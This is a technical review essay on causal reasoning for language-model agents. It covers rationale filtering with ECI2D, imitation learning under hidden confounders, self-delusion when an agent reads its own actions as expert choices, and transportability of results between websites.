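Their practical point doesn't need the theorem. The usual filter scores a demonstration 1 if its answer ŷ equals the correct answer y, and 0 otherwise. The score doesn't depend on the rationale, so "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 × 2 = 4" both pass.

ECI2D tests the rationale on other questions. The model writes each rationale together with a short Python program that does the same calculation. ECI2D then finds three similar questions in the training data. It compares sentence embeddings to get a list of fifteen candidates, and a language model picks the ones that share the original question's logic. Another prompt puts the new question's numbers into the program and leaves the rest unchanged. With N similar questions, the demonstration stays in the pool if

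(1/N) · Σ_j 1(ŷ_j = y_j) ≥ δ

where ŷ_j is the program's output for similar question j and y_j is the correct answer. For maths, δ is 1, so the program must be right on all three. The program that adds gives 8 pens for 3 boxes of 5, so ECI2D discards it. Some questions depend on common sense, and no calculation can settle them. For those, the program can call a language model to answer small sub-questions.

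When a new question arrives, the model receives the most similar surviving demonstrations as both text and code. It answers in ordinary language without running any program.

### How much the filter adds

Ye and colleagues tested the method mainly on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They took maths demonstrations from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and reading demonstrations from DROP, a set of questions about passages of text. Each cell below gives Llama's score, then Qwen's.

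| Demonstrations | GSM8K | Harder maths | DROP | Date Understanding | Object Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, but told to think step by step | 72.0 / 81.9 | 29.8 / 56.2 | 74.9 / 74.7 | 70.8 / 75.2 | 73.2 / 76.8 |
| Hand-written | 79.0 / 87.0 | 32.0 / 58.2 | 76.5 / 79.2 | 73.2 / 79.2 | 86.0 / 77.2 |
| Self-written, correct answers only | 81.9 / 91.6 | 36.9 / 58.1 | 75.0 / 72.7 | 53.6 / 75.6 | 77.6 / 79.6 |
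| The same, with code | 73.4 / 84.9 | 36.8 / 62.1 | 78.0 / 79.2 | 57.6 / 72.8 | 73.6 / 83.6 |
| ECI2D | 82.1 / 91.7 | 37.7 / 65.3 | 80.9 / 80.5 | 62.8 / 78.0 | 80.0 / 85.2 |

The harder maths problems are variants of GSM8K questions with two extra clauses. ECI2D gained 7.2 points on them with Qwen, and 7.8 on DROP, compared with keeping every correct answer. Its gains on GSM8K itself were only about 0.2 points, which Ye and colleagues acknowledge is within the variation between repeated runs.

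ECI2D also kept far fewer demonstrations than the usual filter. It kept 52% of Llama's maths demonstrations and 57% of Qwen's, compared with 86% and 93% for the usual filter. For reading, it kept 27% and 32%, compared with 63% and 71%. The smaller pool doesn't explain the improvement, because when Ye and colleagues randomly cut Llama's ordinary pool to the same size, Llama's scores fell on all three benchmarks they tried.

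The row for unfiltered demonstrations with code separates the effect of the filter from that of the format. Qwen's score on DROP rose from 72.7 to 79.2 when its demonstrations included programs, and to 80.5 when they were also filtered. Most of that gain came from the code, although Ye and colleagues credit the filter and not the code. On the harder maths, code added 4.0 points and filtering added 3.2. The filter does seem to help, since ECI2D beat the unfiltered version with code on all nine benchmarks with both models, by 0.9 to 8.7 points.

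A stricter filter, which required each program to work on five similar questions instead of three, lowered Qwen's score on the harder maths from 65.3 to 56.3, below its score without any such test. Ye and colleagues suggest that the additional questions were less similar to the original, so sound programs failed on them and the pool lost variety. If so, the test's result depends heavily on which questions count as similar.

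Hand-written examples still beat ECI2D's on Date Understanding with both models, and on Object Counting with Llama but not with Qwen. Llama even did better on Date Understanding with no examples (70.8) than with ECI2D's (62.8). Ye and colleagues point out that ECI2D's demonstrations came from DROP, where questions about time concern historical events and don't require date calculations. The hand-written examples came from the same benchmark as the test questions. A rationale that works on three similar DROP questions can still be useless, or even distracting, for calculating a date.

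### A valid method is not always the cause

Ye and colleagues describe their test as an intervention on the rationale, do(R = r), and say that it identifies rationales that caused the model's answer. But when ECI2D tests a program, a Python interpreter computes the answer. The model's own way of getting from question to answer plays no part, so the test can't reveal what that was. The pen example has four possible cases:

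| What the model wrote | The rationale produced the answer | The model knew the answer first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 = 4 | Passes | Passes |
| 2 + 2 = 4 | Fails | Fails |

The result depends only on the row, so the test detects whether a method is valid, not whether it caused the answer. Ye and colleagues accept that a rationale can pass without having caused the answer, but they maintain that any rationale that did cause it must pass. A model that actually got 4 by adding is a counterexample. Their claim holds only if a "faithful" rationale must, by definition, also be correct for every similar question, as they assume in an appendix.

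ECI2D could also approve a faulty rationale if the model corrects the mistake when it writes the code, because the code would then work. Ye and colleagues mention this possibility but did not measure how often it happens.

Validity may be enough for someone who only wants good demonstrations, since a model can learn to multiply from "2 × 2 = 4" however that text came about. But how the text came about matters to someone who wants to know whether a model's written reasoning explains its behaviour.

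To find that out, a researcher has to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) do this in *Correlation or Causation* with the text a model writes before its answer, much as activation patching does with internal states. They replace the reasoning with random reasoning and keep the question the same. In a separate test, they leave the reasoning unchanged and add a misleading hint to the question, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. If only the change to the reasoning significantly lowers accuracy, they conclude that the model follows the chain from question to reasoning to answer.

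With random reasoning, GPT-4's accuracy on three-digit multiplication fell from 81.6% to 4.0%, so its answers depended on the reasoning text. Its accuracy on nine-digit addition fell only from 99.8% to 99.4%, so it evidently didn't need the written steps to get the answer. Correct written steps for addition would still pass a test like ECI2D's, because the procedure works for other numbers.

Fu and colleagues tested five ordinary language models on six tasks each and found the chain in 30% of cases, compared with 63% for five models trained to reason at length before answering. Their method is limited, because random reasoning is a drastic change that may confuse a model in several ways, and a drop too small to be significant doesn't prove that the reasoning has no effect.

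They also gave GPT-3.5 randomly chosen demonstrations. They measured each effect as a share of the largest possible drop in accuracy. The average effect of random reasoning was 40% without demonstrations and 47% to 50% with two, four or eight. The effect of the misleading hint fell from 16% to between 6% and 10%. The model still followed the chain on only two or three of the six tasks, so the demonstrations only slightly changed how it reached its answers.

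### An experiment that could credit the graph

The graph in *DICE* separates the lesson of a demonstration from its incidental details, so the natural experiment is to vary each while holding the other fixed. A researcher can vary the lesson by building two versions of the search tool, one where shorter names usually work and another where they usually fail but related pages help. Records from the two versions then support opposite lessons without any forged results. The researcher can vary the details by swapping the company's name in each record for one that has no bearing on the new task.

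Next, the researcher saves a run at the point where the agent's search for a full company name has just failed. The agent continues from there many times with a different record in its prompt, while everything else stays the same. Suppose it shortens the name this often:

| Lesson of the record | Record about company A | Record about company B |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter names work | 80% | 60% |
| Shorter names fail | 30% | 10% |

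Changing the lesson moves the agent's choice by 50 points, and changing the company moves it by 20. The figures would be the same in both columns if the agent used only the lesson, and the same in both rows if it ignored the lesson. The researcher should also let each run finish in the version of the tool that its record came from, to see how many tasks the agent fails because of the irrelevant name. Details that carry real information, such as a quirk of the demonstrated page, need a separate test because an agent may be right to respond to them.

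Results can also differ between runs by chance. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), which compares runs of a search agent with and without a document, switches off random sampling and uses identical hardware. A language model's output can still vary under these conditions, so the researcher should repeat some runs with exactly the same prompt to see how much the results differ. *Bridge Evidence* also concludes that a document's usefulness judged in isolation doesn't predict its causal effect in a search of several steps, which is a reason to measure what the agent does rather than rely on relevance scores.

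*How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026) already does part of this experiment, keeping the procedure in a demonstration the same and changing its layout. Out of 43 tasks, an agent completed 33 with no demonstration, 37 with a flat list of actions and 39 with the same actions grouped into larger operations. The two-task difference between the layouts could be chance. If it is real, layout affects what the agent does even when the lesson stays the same, and the *DICE* graph has no arrow for that effect.

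Evidence that agents respond to lessons and details would not explain why DICE works. An experiment to explain it would compare choosing demonstrations by plain similarity, by ordinary summaries and by summaries of transferable knowledge. It would use each method both once per task and at every step, with the same number of demonstrations. Choosing demonstrations at random at every step would show how much variety alone contributes.

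The pool should also include records that resemble the new task but teach the wrong lesson, and records that look different but teach the right one, so that similarity no longer predicts usefulness. If summaries of transferable knowledge lead DICE to the useful records while plain similarity leads to the lookalikes, then distinguishing lessons from details helps with choosing records. This result wouldn't support every arrow in the graph, because transferable knowledge could still be either a cause of the demonstration or a summary of it.

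A researcher could also test the claim that irrelevant details do harm by replacing names and other such details in every record with neutral placeholders, then rerunning the selection methods. If DICE helps by keeping misleading details away from the agent, its lead over plain similarity should shrink. If the lead stays the same, DICE must help in some other way, perhaps by finding lessons that plain similarity misses.

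These comparisons need more tasks than the existing tests used. DICE led KATE by 3 points on ALFWorld's 134 tasks. If two methods give different outcomes on 15% of tasks, a researcher needs about 1,300 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

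## What if the demonstrator knew something the agent does not?

A human driver may swerve because of a horn, while a car that learns from recordings of that driver has cameras but no microphone. A fact about the situation, such as a car alongside, is then a common cause of the driver's action and its outcome. A learner that copies the driver's actions without knowing that fact may do much worse than the driver. Whether it does depends on what else it can observe, and people can sometimes use a causal graph to work out the answer.

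### A horn the camera cannot record

Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2021), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, describe the driver with simple equations. Let F, B and S stand for the traffic in front, behind and to the side, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The horn H, the driver's action X and the outcome Y are

H := F ⊕ B ⊕ S

X := H

Y := 1 if X = F ⊕ B ⊕ S, and 0 otherwise

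The symbol ⊕ means the result is 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The driver always succeeds (Y = 1). A learner with cameras facing all three ways can learn the rule X = F ⊕ B ⊕ S from the recordings, so it also always succeeds, without hearing anything. Without the side camera, the learner sees only F and B, which leave both values of S equally likely, so every policy succeeds half the time, however many recordings the learner has.

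In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020) worked out the general condition for a single action. They call the expert's performance imitable if the learner can use the recorded data alone to compute a policy that gives the same distribution of outcomes as the expert's in every structural causal model that fits the graph. The learner doesn't need to observe the outcome Y or know what the expert was trying to achieve.

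To apply their test, delete the arrows that leave X. The expert's performance is imitable exactly when some set Z of variables that the learner can see before acting d-separates X from Y in the remaining graph. The learner then copies how often the expert took each action for each value of Z:

π(x | z) = P(x | z)

This works because, once Z is fixed, no hidden common cause connects the expert's action to the outcome. Setting X therefore has the same effect as observing it, P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | x, z), and the learner's results match the expert's:

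P(y | do(π)) = Σ_z P(z) · Σ_x P(x | z) · P(y | x, z) = P(y)

In the horn example, deleting X → Y leaves only paths that run back through the horn, such as X ← H ← S → Y. Conditioning on F, B and S blocks them all, so the graph passes. If the learner can't see S, no other variable it can see blocks that path, so the graph fails.

A hidden influence on the expert isn't always a problem. Zhang and colleagues also consider drone recordings of a highway, which don't show the tail light of the car in front. If the tail light affects both the driver's acceleration and the outcome, the learner can't use the recordings to block the path acceleration ← tail light → outcome. If it affects only the acceleration, that path doesn't exist, and copying the driver works even if the learner can't tell why the driver sped up or slowed down.

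If a graph fails the test, imitation is guaranteed to fail for some choice of equations, but not necessarily for all of them. The rule with ⊕ is a worst case because two of the three views are useless without the third. If side traffic rarely mattered, a learner without the side camera would do nearly as well as the driver. Zhang and colleagues show that the numbers in the recorded data can sometimes make imitation possible when the graph alone does not.

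### Several actions in a row

An agent takes many actions, and checking each one separately can give the wrong answer. Kumor and colleagues show this with two hidden coins, U₁ and U₂. The expert knows U₁ when taking the first action and sees Z before taking the second:

X₁ := U₁

Z := U₁ ⊕ U₂

X₂ := Z

Y := 1 if X₁ ⊕ X₂ = U₂, and 0 otherwise

The expert always succeeds. The learner sees Z but neither coin, so it can copy the second action perfectly but not the first. It has to guess the first action and therefore succeeds half the time. Yet both actions pass an older test that checks each action while holding the later ones fixed.

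Kumor and colleagues' criterion checks actions from last to first, replacing all later actions with the learner's versions before checking each one. When the learner's second action depends on Z, the path X₁ ← U₁ → Z → X₂ → Y is open, so the first action fails the criterion. An action can also pass if it no longer affects the outcome once the learner has taken its later actions. For example, a bad first search may do no harm if the next search doesn't depend on it.

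### Noise that nobody sees

Recorded actions can also reflect influences the expert didn't know about. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives the example of airline fares. The people who set profit margins know about holidays and events that the dataset leaves out. Changes in operating costs also affect the final price, but nobody knows them when the margins are set. A learner should try to infer what the experts knew and ignore the effect of the cost changes.

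Let s_t be the recorded state, u_t what only the expert sees, e_t the noise that nobody sees and a_t the recorded action. Shao and colleagues assume that the noise is simply added to the expert's choice:

a_t = π_E(s_t, u_t) + e_t

The learner can't see u_t, but the history h_t may contain clues about it. The closest it can come to the expert is therefore the expert's average choice given that history:

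π_h(h_t) = E[ π_E(s_t, u_t) | h_t ]

Ordinary behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict the recorded action, learns this average plus E[e_t | h_t]. The extra term usually isn't zero, because the noise also affected the states in the history.

Suppose the expert's rule is to match a rival's fare, and rising fuel costs push up both fares. Let s be the rival's fare, z the part of it that was settled long ago and e the fuel cost, all measured as differences from their averages:

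s := z + e

a := s + e

If z and e are independent and equally variable, the airline's fare is on average 1.50 dollars higher whenever the rival's is 1 dollar higher, so a cloned policy would overreact to the rival's fare. But z is unrelated to fuel costs, so when z rises by 1 dollar, both fares rise by 1 dollar. This shows that the airline's rule is to match changes in the rival's fare dollar for dollar. Statisticians call a variable like z an instrument. It must be independent of the noise, help to predict the state and affect the action only through the state.

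Shao and colleagues use the old part of each trajectory as the instrument. They assume that noise at one step is independent of noise k steps earlier, so the history up to step t − k says nothing about e_t. Averaging over the noise then gives

E[ a_t | h_(t−k) ] = E[ π_h(h_t) | h_(t−k) ]

Their algorithm first learns to predict the recent history and the action from the older history, then fits a policy to those predictions. It outperformed earlier causal methods in simulated control tasks. The longer the noise lasts, the older the instrument has to be and the less information it gives about the current state. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) also uses instruments and allows noise to persist over any number of actions.

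The method suits actions such as fares and steering angles, where adding noise makes sense. It is harder to apply to an agent that chooses between two search queries.

### Teachers with the answer

Even without noise, copying an expert's average choice can be a poor policy. Suppose the person who recorded the company searches could see the tool's full index, and so always knew whether to shorten the name or look for a related page. If each option was right half the time, an agent that can't see the index and picks each equally often will succeed half the time and earn 0.5 points on average. It would have earned 0.7 by reading the help page, but the recordings never show anyone doing so because the demonstrator already knew which option was right.

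This problem arises for language models when a teacher model is given a reference solution that the student isn't. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the teacher is the same model as the student but with the reference in its prompt. When a 1.7-billion-parameter model continued from failed attempts, it reached the right answer in 77% of cases with the reference and 37% without it. With an unrelated reference, the figure was 32%, so the advantage came from the reference's content. The paper proves that, under a common training loss, the best student reproduces the teacher's behaviour averaged over the references the student isn't given. Training on such cases can therefore make the student less certain without making it more accurate.

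How much harm this does depends on what the teacher knows. In *DOPD* (2026), students did worse when their teacher had seen the final answer than when it had no extra information. The largest gains, of 8.3 and 10.4 points, came from teachers that had seen high-level hints for each step without the detailed working. A student can learn to produce such hints itself, but copying an answer doesn't help it solve the next problem. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, also attributes the harm to the type of information rather than the training method.

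### More information, worse driving

Imitation can go wrong even when the learner sees everything the expert saw. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. One model learns from images that include the dashboard, and another from the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but the first drives badly because it has learned to brake when the light is on.

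A driver who brakes for a pedestrian keeps braking for a while, so the brake light is an excellent predictor of whether the driver is braking. Suppose a recording has 100 steps, the driver brakes from step 41 to step 50, and the light lags the brake by one step. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong only at steps 41 and 51, so it is 98% accurate. But a car that follows this rule on the road never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car has braked.

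This doesn't contradict the theorem that more information never hurts an ideal predictor, because the probabilities the model learned from the recordings no longer hold once it is driving. The light then reflects the model's own last action instead of a good driver's.

To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained models on five control tasks and video games. In one condition, they added the expert's previous action to the input, as an extra number or as a symbol on the screen. In the other, they replaced it with noise or left the image unchanged. The models with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves in new recordings more accurately but scored lower when they played.

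De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment in the driving game Grand Theft Auto V, in which one model saw the car's past positions and another did not:

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions needed | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The uncertainty on the last two rows is large, but all three driving measures favour the model with less information.

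Recordings alone can't show which inputs the expert used, so de Haan and colleagues ran experiments. With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes of the expert's action. They trained one network to work with any of these sets by randomly switching inputs off. They ran versions of it with different inputs switched on and used the total reward of each run to estimate which inputs helped. Alternatively, they asked the expert what to do in situations where the versions disagreed most.

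In two simple control tasks, running the versions identified the true causes after tens of attempts and restored most of the lost performance. It also raised scores in all three video games, and in two of them the scores matched those of models that had never seen the misleading symbol. Asking the expert helped in the control tasks but not in the games.

The remedy works best when each input represents one thing, because switching off an input that mixes several removes useful information along with the distraction. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the inputs of one task together, the average reward fell from −137 to −145 when the remedy used test runs, and from −140 to −165 when it used expert answers.

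Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, tried to drop this requirement. They trained a simulated two-armed robot to pick up a red cube and pass it from one hand to the other, with six other cubes on the table. When they removed the six cubes, the standard method's performance fell sharply. They then added de Haan and colleagues' switches to the robot's image features and chose the best setting by trial. Without the six cubes, this version did much better than the standard method and about as well as one trained on many randomised scenes.

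Chen and colleagues prove that the rule linking the true causes to the action is well defined even if the inputs influence one another. The proof doesn't guarantee that any single image feature separates the red cube from the others, so the evidence that the switches work comes from experiments.

### The prize and the frog

Another failure occurs when a model treats its own actions as if a knowledgeable expert had chosen them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told which box holds the prize always opens that one. A model learns from many recordings of the expert's choices, but the recordings don't include what the expert has been told.

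Let Θ be the box with the prize, A the box that is opened and O what is inside. Θ has arrows to A and O, and A has an arrow to O. Each box holds the prize half the time, so the model predicts that the expert will open either with probability one half. If the model watches the expert open box 1, it can correctly infer that the prize is there:

P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = (½ · 1) / (½ · 1 + ½ · 0) = 1

P(prize | A = 1) = 1

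Now suppose the model has to choose a box itself. It samples from its own prediction and happens to pick box 1. If it conditions on that choice as before, it becomes certain of winning, and it would be equally certain if it had picked box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

The right calculation treats the choice as an intervention. The model chose without knowing Θ, so do(A = 1) removes the arrow from Θ to A, and the choice reveals nothing about the prize:

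P(Θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) = P(Θ = 1) = ½

P(prize | do(A = 1)) = Σ_θ P(θ) · P(prize | θ, A = 1) = ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½

As with the kidney-stone data, the model needs the graph to choose between the two calculations. If opening a box caused the prize to appear in it, the first calculation would be correct.

For a series of choices, Ortega and colleagues' rule is to condition on past observations but treat the agent's past actions as interventions:

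a_(t+1) ~ P( A_(t+1) | do(a_1, …, a_t), o_1, …, o_t )

The agent updates its beliefs about the task using only the results of its actions, samples one possible task from those beliefs, and does what an expert on that task would do. This is Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing exploration against reward. Under broad conditions, the agent's behaviour converges to the expert's.

They compared the two approaches on a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time. Each arm starts with a 20% chance of being the best, and a single pull changes the agent's belief about the arm it chose as follows:

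| Result of the pull | Belief if the choice counts as evidence | Belief if the choice is an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Payout | 82% | 43% |
| No payout | 33% | 8% |

The deluded agent becomes more confident that an arm is the best after choosing it, even when the arm gives no reward. An expert is six times as likely to choose an arm if it is the best, while a failure is only three times as likely if it is not, so the choice outweighs the failure as evidence. Ten failures in a row on the same arm would make the agent 99.6% sure that the arm is the best.

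Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each approach. In one run, the agent that conditioned on its choices pulled one wrong arm 19 times and won 5 times. In another, it pulled a different wrong arm 14 times, and in the third it found the best arm. The agent that treated its choices as interventions pulled the best arm in at least eight of the last ten rounds in all three runs.

A model can learn the correct rule if an expert is present during training. The model acts, the expert names the action it would have taken, and the training loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action. Recordings alone aren't enough, no matter how many are collected. If the model opens box 2 where the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. A different recording in which the expert opened box 2 doesn't help either, because the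 prize was in box 2 that time.

### An agent that reads its own record

A language-model agent's prompt contains its own past actions, often in the same format as the demonstrations above them. A model that only predicts text may treat those actions as more work by the expert who wrote the demonstrations. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author in writing usually know who it is, so the model may take its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and base the rest of its answer on it.

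An agent can make the same mistake with demonstrations it produced itself, such as the successful runs in DICE's pool. These records contain evidence because the environment determined the outcomes. But on the slot machine, a payout on a randomly chosen arm justifies a belief of only 43%, while an agent that mistakes the record for an expert's would reach 82%.

Keeping only the successes makes this worse. If an agent pulls a bad arm ten times, the pool may include two or three successes and none of the failures. An agent that reads the pool without accounting for the missing failures could conclude that the arm is good.

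Informative observations can remove the problem. If the agent knows Θ, its own choice can't tell it anything more about where the prize is, and the two calculations agree. They also agree when the observations reveal Θ soon afterwards. Suppose the expert in the box example errs 1% of the time. A deluded model starts out 99% sure of its choice, but as soon as it opens the box and finds a frog, it knows the prize is in the other one. (If the expert never erred, finding a frog would be impossible according to the model, and conditioning would give no answer at all.)

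An agent in ALFWorld may be overconfident about what is in a drawer, but it can find out by opening it. Overconfidence is more dangerous when an agent writes a long answer from memory or gets ambiguous search results, because nothing then corrects its guess. Ortega and colleagues likewise expect the two calculations to differ most when observations provide little information about the hidden fact and the agent can't collect more.

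### Tests on models

Douglas and colleagues produced the delusion in a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. They trained it on games in which experts opened a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the other five had new random settings each time, which only the experts knew. The model learned that experts always open the lock, so it predicted that its own guesses would open it too.

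Douglas and colleagues then trained the model further on its own games, labelled with their true results. Their measure of delusion, the divergence between the model's predicted chance of success and the true chance, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's rate of finding the code hardly changed (16.3% before and 17.1% after). The extra training corrected the model's confidence but couldn't supply the missing information. Chatbot developers also train models on the models' own outputs, which may reduce the problem, but Douglas and colleagues left tests on full-scale language models to future work.

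*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) later reported behaviour close to the prize-or-frog mistake in such models. The models answered a question, received advice and then gave a final answer. If they could see their first answer, they were more confident in it and less willing to change it, although seeing it gave them no relevant new information. One possible defence of this behaviour is that an earlier answer is a clue to the computation that produced it, which the model can't otherwise see.

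In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek chose 100 times between two options with equal chances of reward. With its randomness turned down, Gemini-2.5 picked the first option 61% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 44 points between runs. For people, the figures were 49% and 18 points. A spread as large as Gemini-2.5's means that most runs stayed almost entirely with one option. A deluded agent would do this, but so would an agent that sticks with whichever option rewards it first, a habit that didn't lower the expected reward here because the two options were equally good.

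Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested whether language models choose an action just because it appears often in their history. They gave Gemma 2 models histories of random choices among ten buttons, followed by up to 100 repetitions of one choice. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, picked the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its rewards were low. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues compare this behaviour to the copying of past actions in imitation learning, and suspect that it comes from training on human text. The larger model's weakness was that it favoured the best button it had tried and left many others untested.

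Some versions of the problem persist in larger models. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total. The prompt assigned a number to each of many words, and in every turn the model received a word and added its number. They rewrote the earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model added properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history but still got worse when the history contained errors.

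The prompt contains every number, so no fact about the task is hidden here. But the model might infer from the errors that the writer is careless, and careless writers usually make more mistakes. The model would then be using its own past actions as evidence about who is acting.

Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier total was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers. The difficulty of each turn also matters, since *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that models kept a written counter correctly when they only had to add 1.

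Extended reasoning may not be a complete solution. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, put failed attempts in the prompts of 11 models on eight reasoning tasks. Performance fell by 10 to 20%, and the new attempts contained errors with a similar structure. Neither outside feedback nor the models' own successful checks removed the effect. A failed attempt at the same problem may be harder to ignore than a wrong total from an earlier turn, because it gives the model a solution to imitate.

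Sinha and colleagues also read records of agents that had failed on realistic tasks. They estimate that 48% of failures on ALFWorld resembled this effect, as did 33% on WebShop and 20% on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The figures are rough because an agent may repeat a mistake when it doesn't know what else to do.

One remedy is to remove old actions from the prompt. Sinha and colleagues found that models kept the running total correct for longer when they saw only the most recent turns. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes a model that wrote code for one method of plotting data and was then asked to switch to another. It carried over a setting from its first answer that caused a bug, but wrote correct code when that answer was removed from the prompt.

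But removing an action isn't the same as treating it as an intervention. An agent that forgets it opened drawer 2 also forgets that the drawer was empty. Under Ortega and colleagues' rule, the agent keeps each action together with its result and discards only the inference that someone must have had a good reason for the action. A developer could therefore keep the actions whose results the agent has seen, and delete or label unsupported guesses.

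The two-box game would test a language model more directly. A researcher could describe the game and report that box 1 has been chosen, in one version by an expert who knew where the prize was, and in the other by the model itself at random. The model should give a probability of 1 that the prize is in box 1 in the first version, and one half in the second. To imitate an agent's working conditions, the researcher should also put the choice in the model's own record, after several demonstrations by the expert, instead of explaining that it was random. If the model answers correctly when told about the random choice, but not when it has to recognise the choice as its own, it can apply the rule to a case described to it but does not apply it when it acts.

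## What must two tasks share for knowledge to carry over?

The common-cause graph covers one demonstration and one decision, and it cannot show how the new task differs from the demonstrated one. For example, an agent may have seen where to find a receipt on one shopping site and then have to find one on another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call the problem of carrying a causal result from one setting to another transportability. Their theory requires us to state what may differ between the two settings, and from that we can work out whether we can use data from the first to answer a question about the second.

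### Selection diagrams

Suppose a researcher has tested clicking "Orders" in the top menu of a source site to find a receipt, and the agent will work on a different site, the target. Let X be the action, Y whether it succeeds, and Z the page layout, which is either old or new.

A selection diagram starts with a causal graph that both settings share. It adds a node S with an arrow into every variable whose mechanism may differ between them, where a mechanism is a variable's function together with the distribution of its noise. For the two sites, the diagram could be

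S → Z → Y ← X, with a further arrow Z → X

The arrow S → Z means that new layouts may be more common on one site than on the other. The absence of an arrow from S to Y represents the assumption that the action is equally likely to work on a given layout on either site. If S had an arrow into every variable, the sites would share no mechanism and the source data would be useless.

Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers usually list "threats" to generalising a result but seldom state the assumptions that would justify generalising it, partly because stated assumptions invite criticism. In a selection diagram, the missing S arrows represent these assumptions. Where no S arrow points to a variable, the researcher assumes that the same mechanism determines that variable in both settings.

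### The transport formula

Write P for probabilities on the source site and P* for probabilities on the target site. Moving to the target is the same as conditioning on S = s*, so

P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s*) · P(z | do(x), s*)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)

The second line splits the pages by layout. The third line requires S and Y to be independent given X and Z in the graph with the arrows into X removed. This holds because the only path left from S to Y is S → Z → Y, and conditioning on Z blocks it. The third line also requires that the action not change the layout, so that P(z | do(x), s*) equals P*(z).

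Suppose the action succeeds on 90% of pages with the old layout and 40% of pages with the new one.

| Site | Old layouts | New layouts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80% |
| Target | 30% | 70% | 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 55% |

The researcher can calculate the 55% without trying the action on the target site, just by counting layouts there.

The difference could change which method an agent should use. Suppose the site's search box succeeds 60% of the time on any layout. The menu is then the better choice on the source site, and the search box is better on the target site. An agent that can see the layout does better still by using the menu on old pages and the search box on new ones, which succeeds on 69% of target pages. This agent needs only the success rates for each layout, which the two sites share, and doesn't need to know how common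 each layout is.

### The same numbers, different answers

A difference in Z between two settings doesn't always call for reweighting. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine applying the results of a Los Angeles medical trial to New York, where people are older. If the researchers recorded language skills instead of age, a difference in skills between the cities might reflect a difference in age, which matters to the treatment, or only an irrelevant difference in how people learn languages.

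The same can happen on the shopping sites. Suppose the researcher recorded blue banners instead of layouts. On the source site, 20% of pages have the banner, and these happen to be the pages with the new layout. On the target site, 70% of pages have it. If the banner still marks the new layout, S has an arrow into the layout, and the action will succeed 55% of the time. But the target site may have the same mix of layouts as the source and simply show more banners. In that case S has an arrow into the banner, and the action will succeed 80% of the time. Because the banner counts are identical in both cases, choosing the right graph requires knowing how the site works.

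The weights also change if the action affects Z. If X is a search query and Z is the kind of results page it produces, the weights must be P*(z | do(x)), the chance of each kind of page after that query on the target site.

### When the source data leave the answer open

Now suppose the "Orders" button may work differently on the target site, which adds an arrow S → Y. The target's success rates might still be 90% and 40%, for an average of 55%. They might instead be reversed, for an average of 75%, or have any other values. All of these fit the source data equally well, so testing the action more on the source site wouldn't help.

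Watching people use the target site may help, but not if they know something the researcher doesn't. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) prove this in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, using a pair of models that can be illustrated with a web task. A page has two buttons, one for each type of account. On the source site, clicking the wrong button triggers a warning. Users know their account type, so they never see the warning, but when researchers assign buttons at random, it appears half the time.

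On the target site, researchers can only watch, and every user sees the warning. The warning may appear whatever the user clicks, or the site may have reversed the rule so that it appears when the user clicks the correct button. Both explanations fit everything the researchers know about the two sites. But an agent that always clicks the first button would see the warning every time under the first explanation and half the time under the second.

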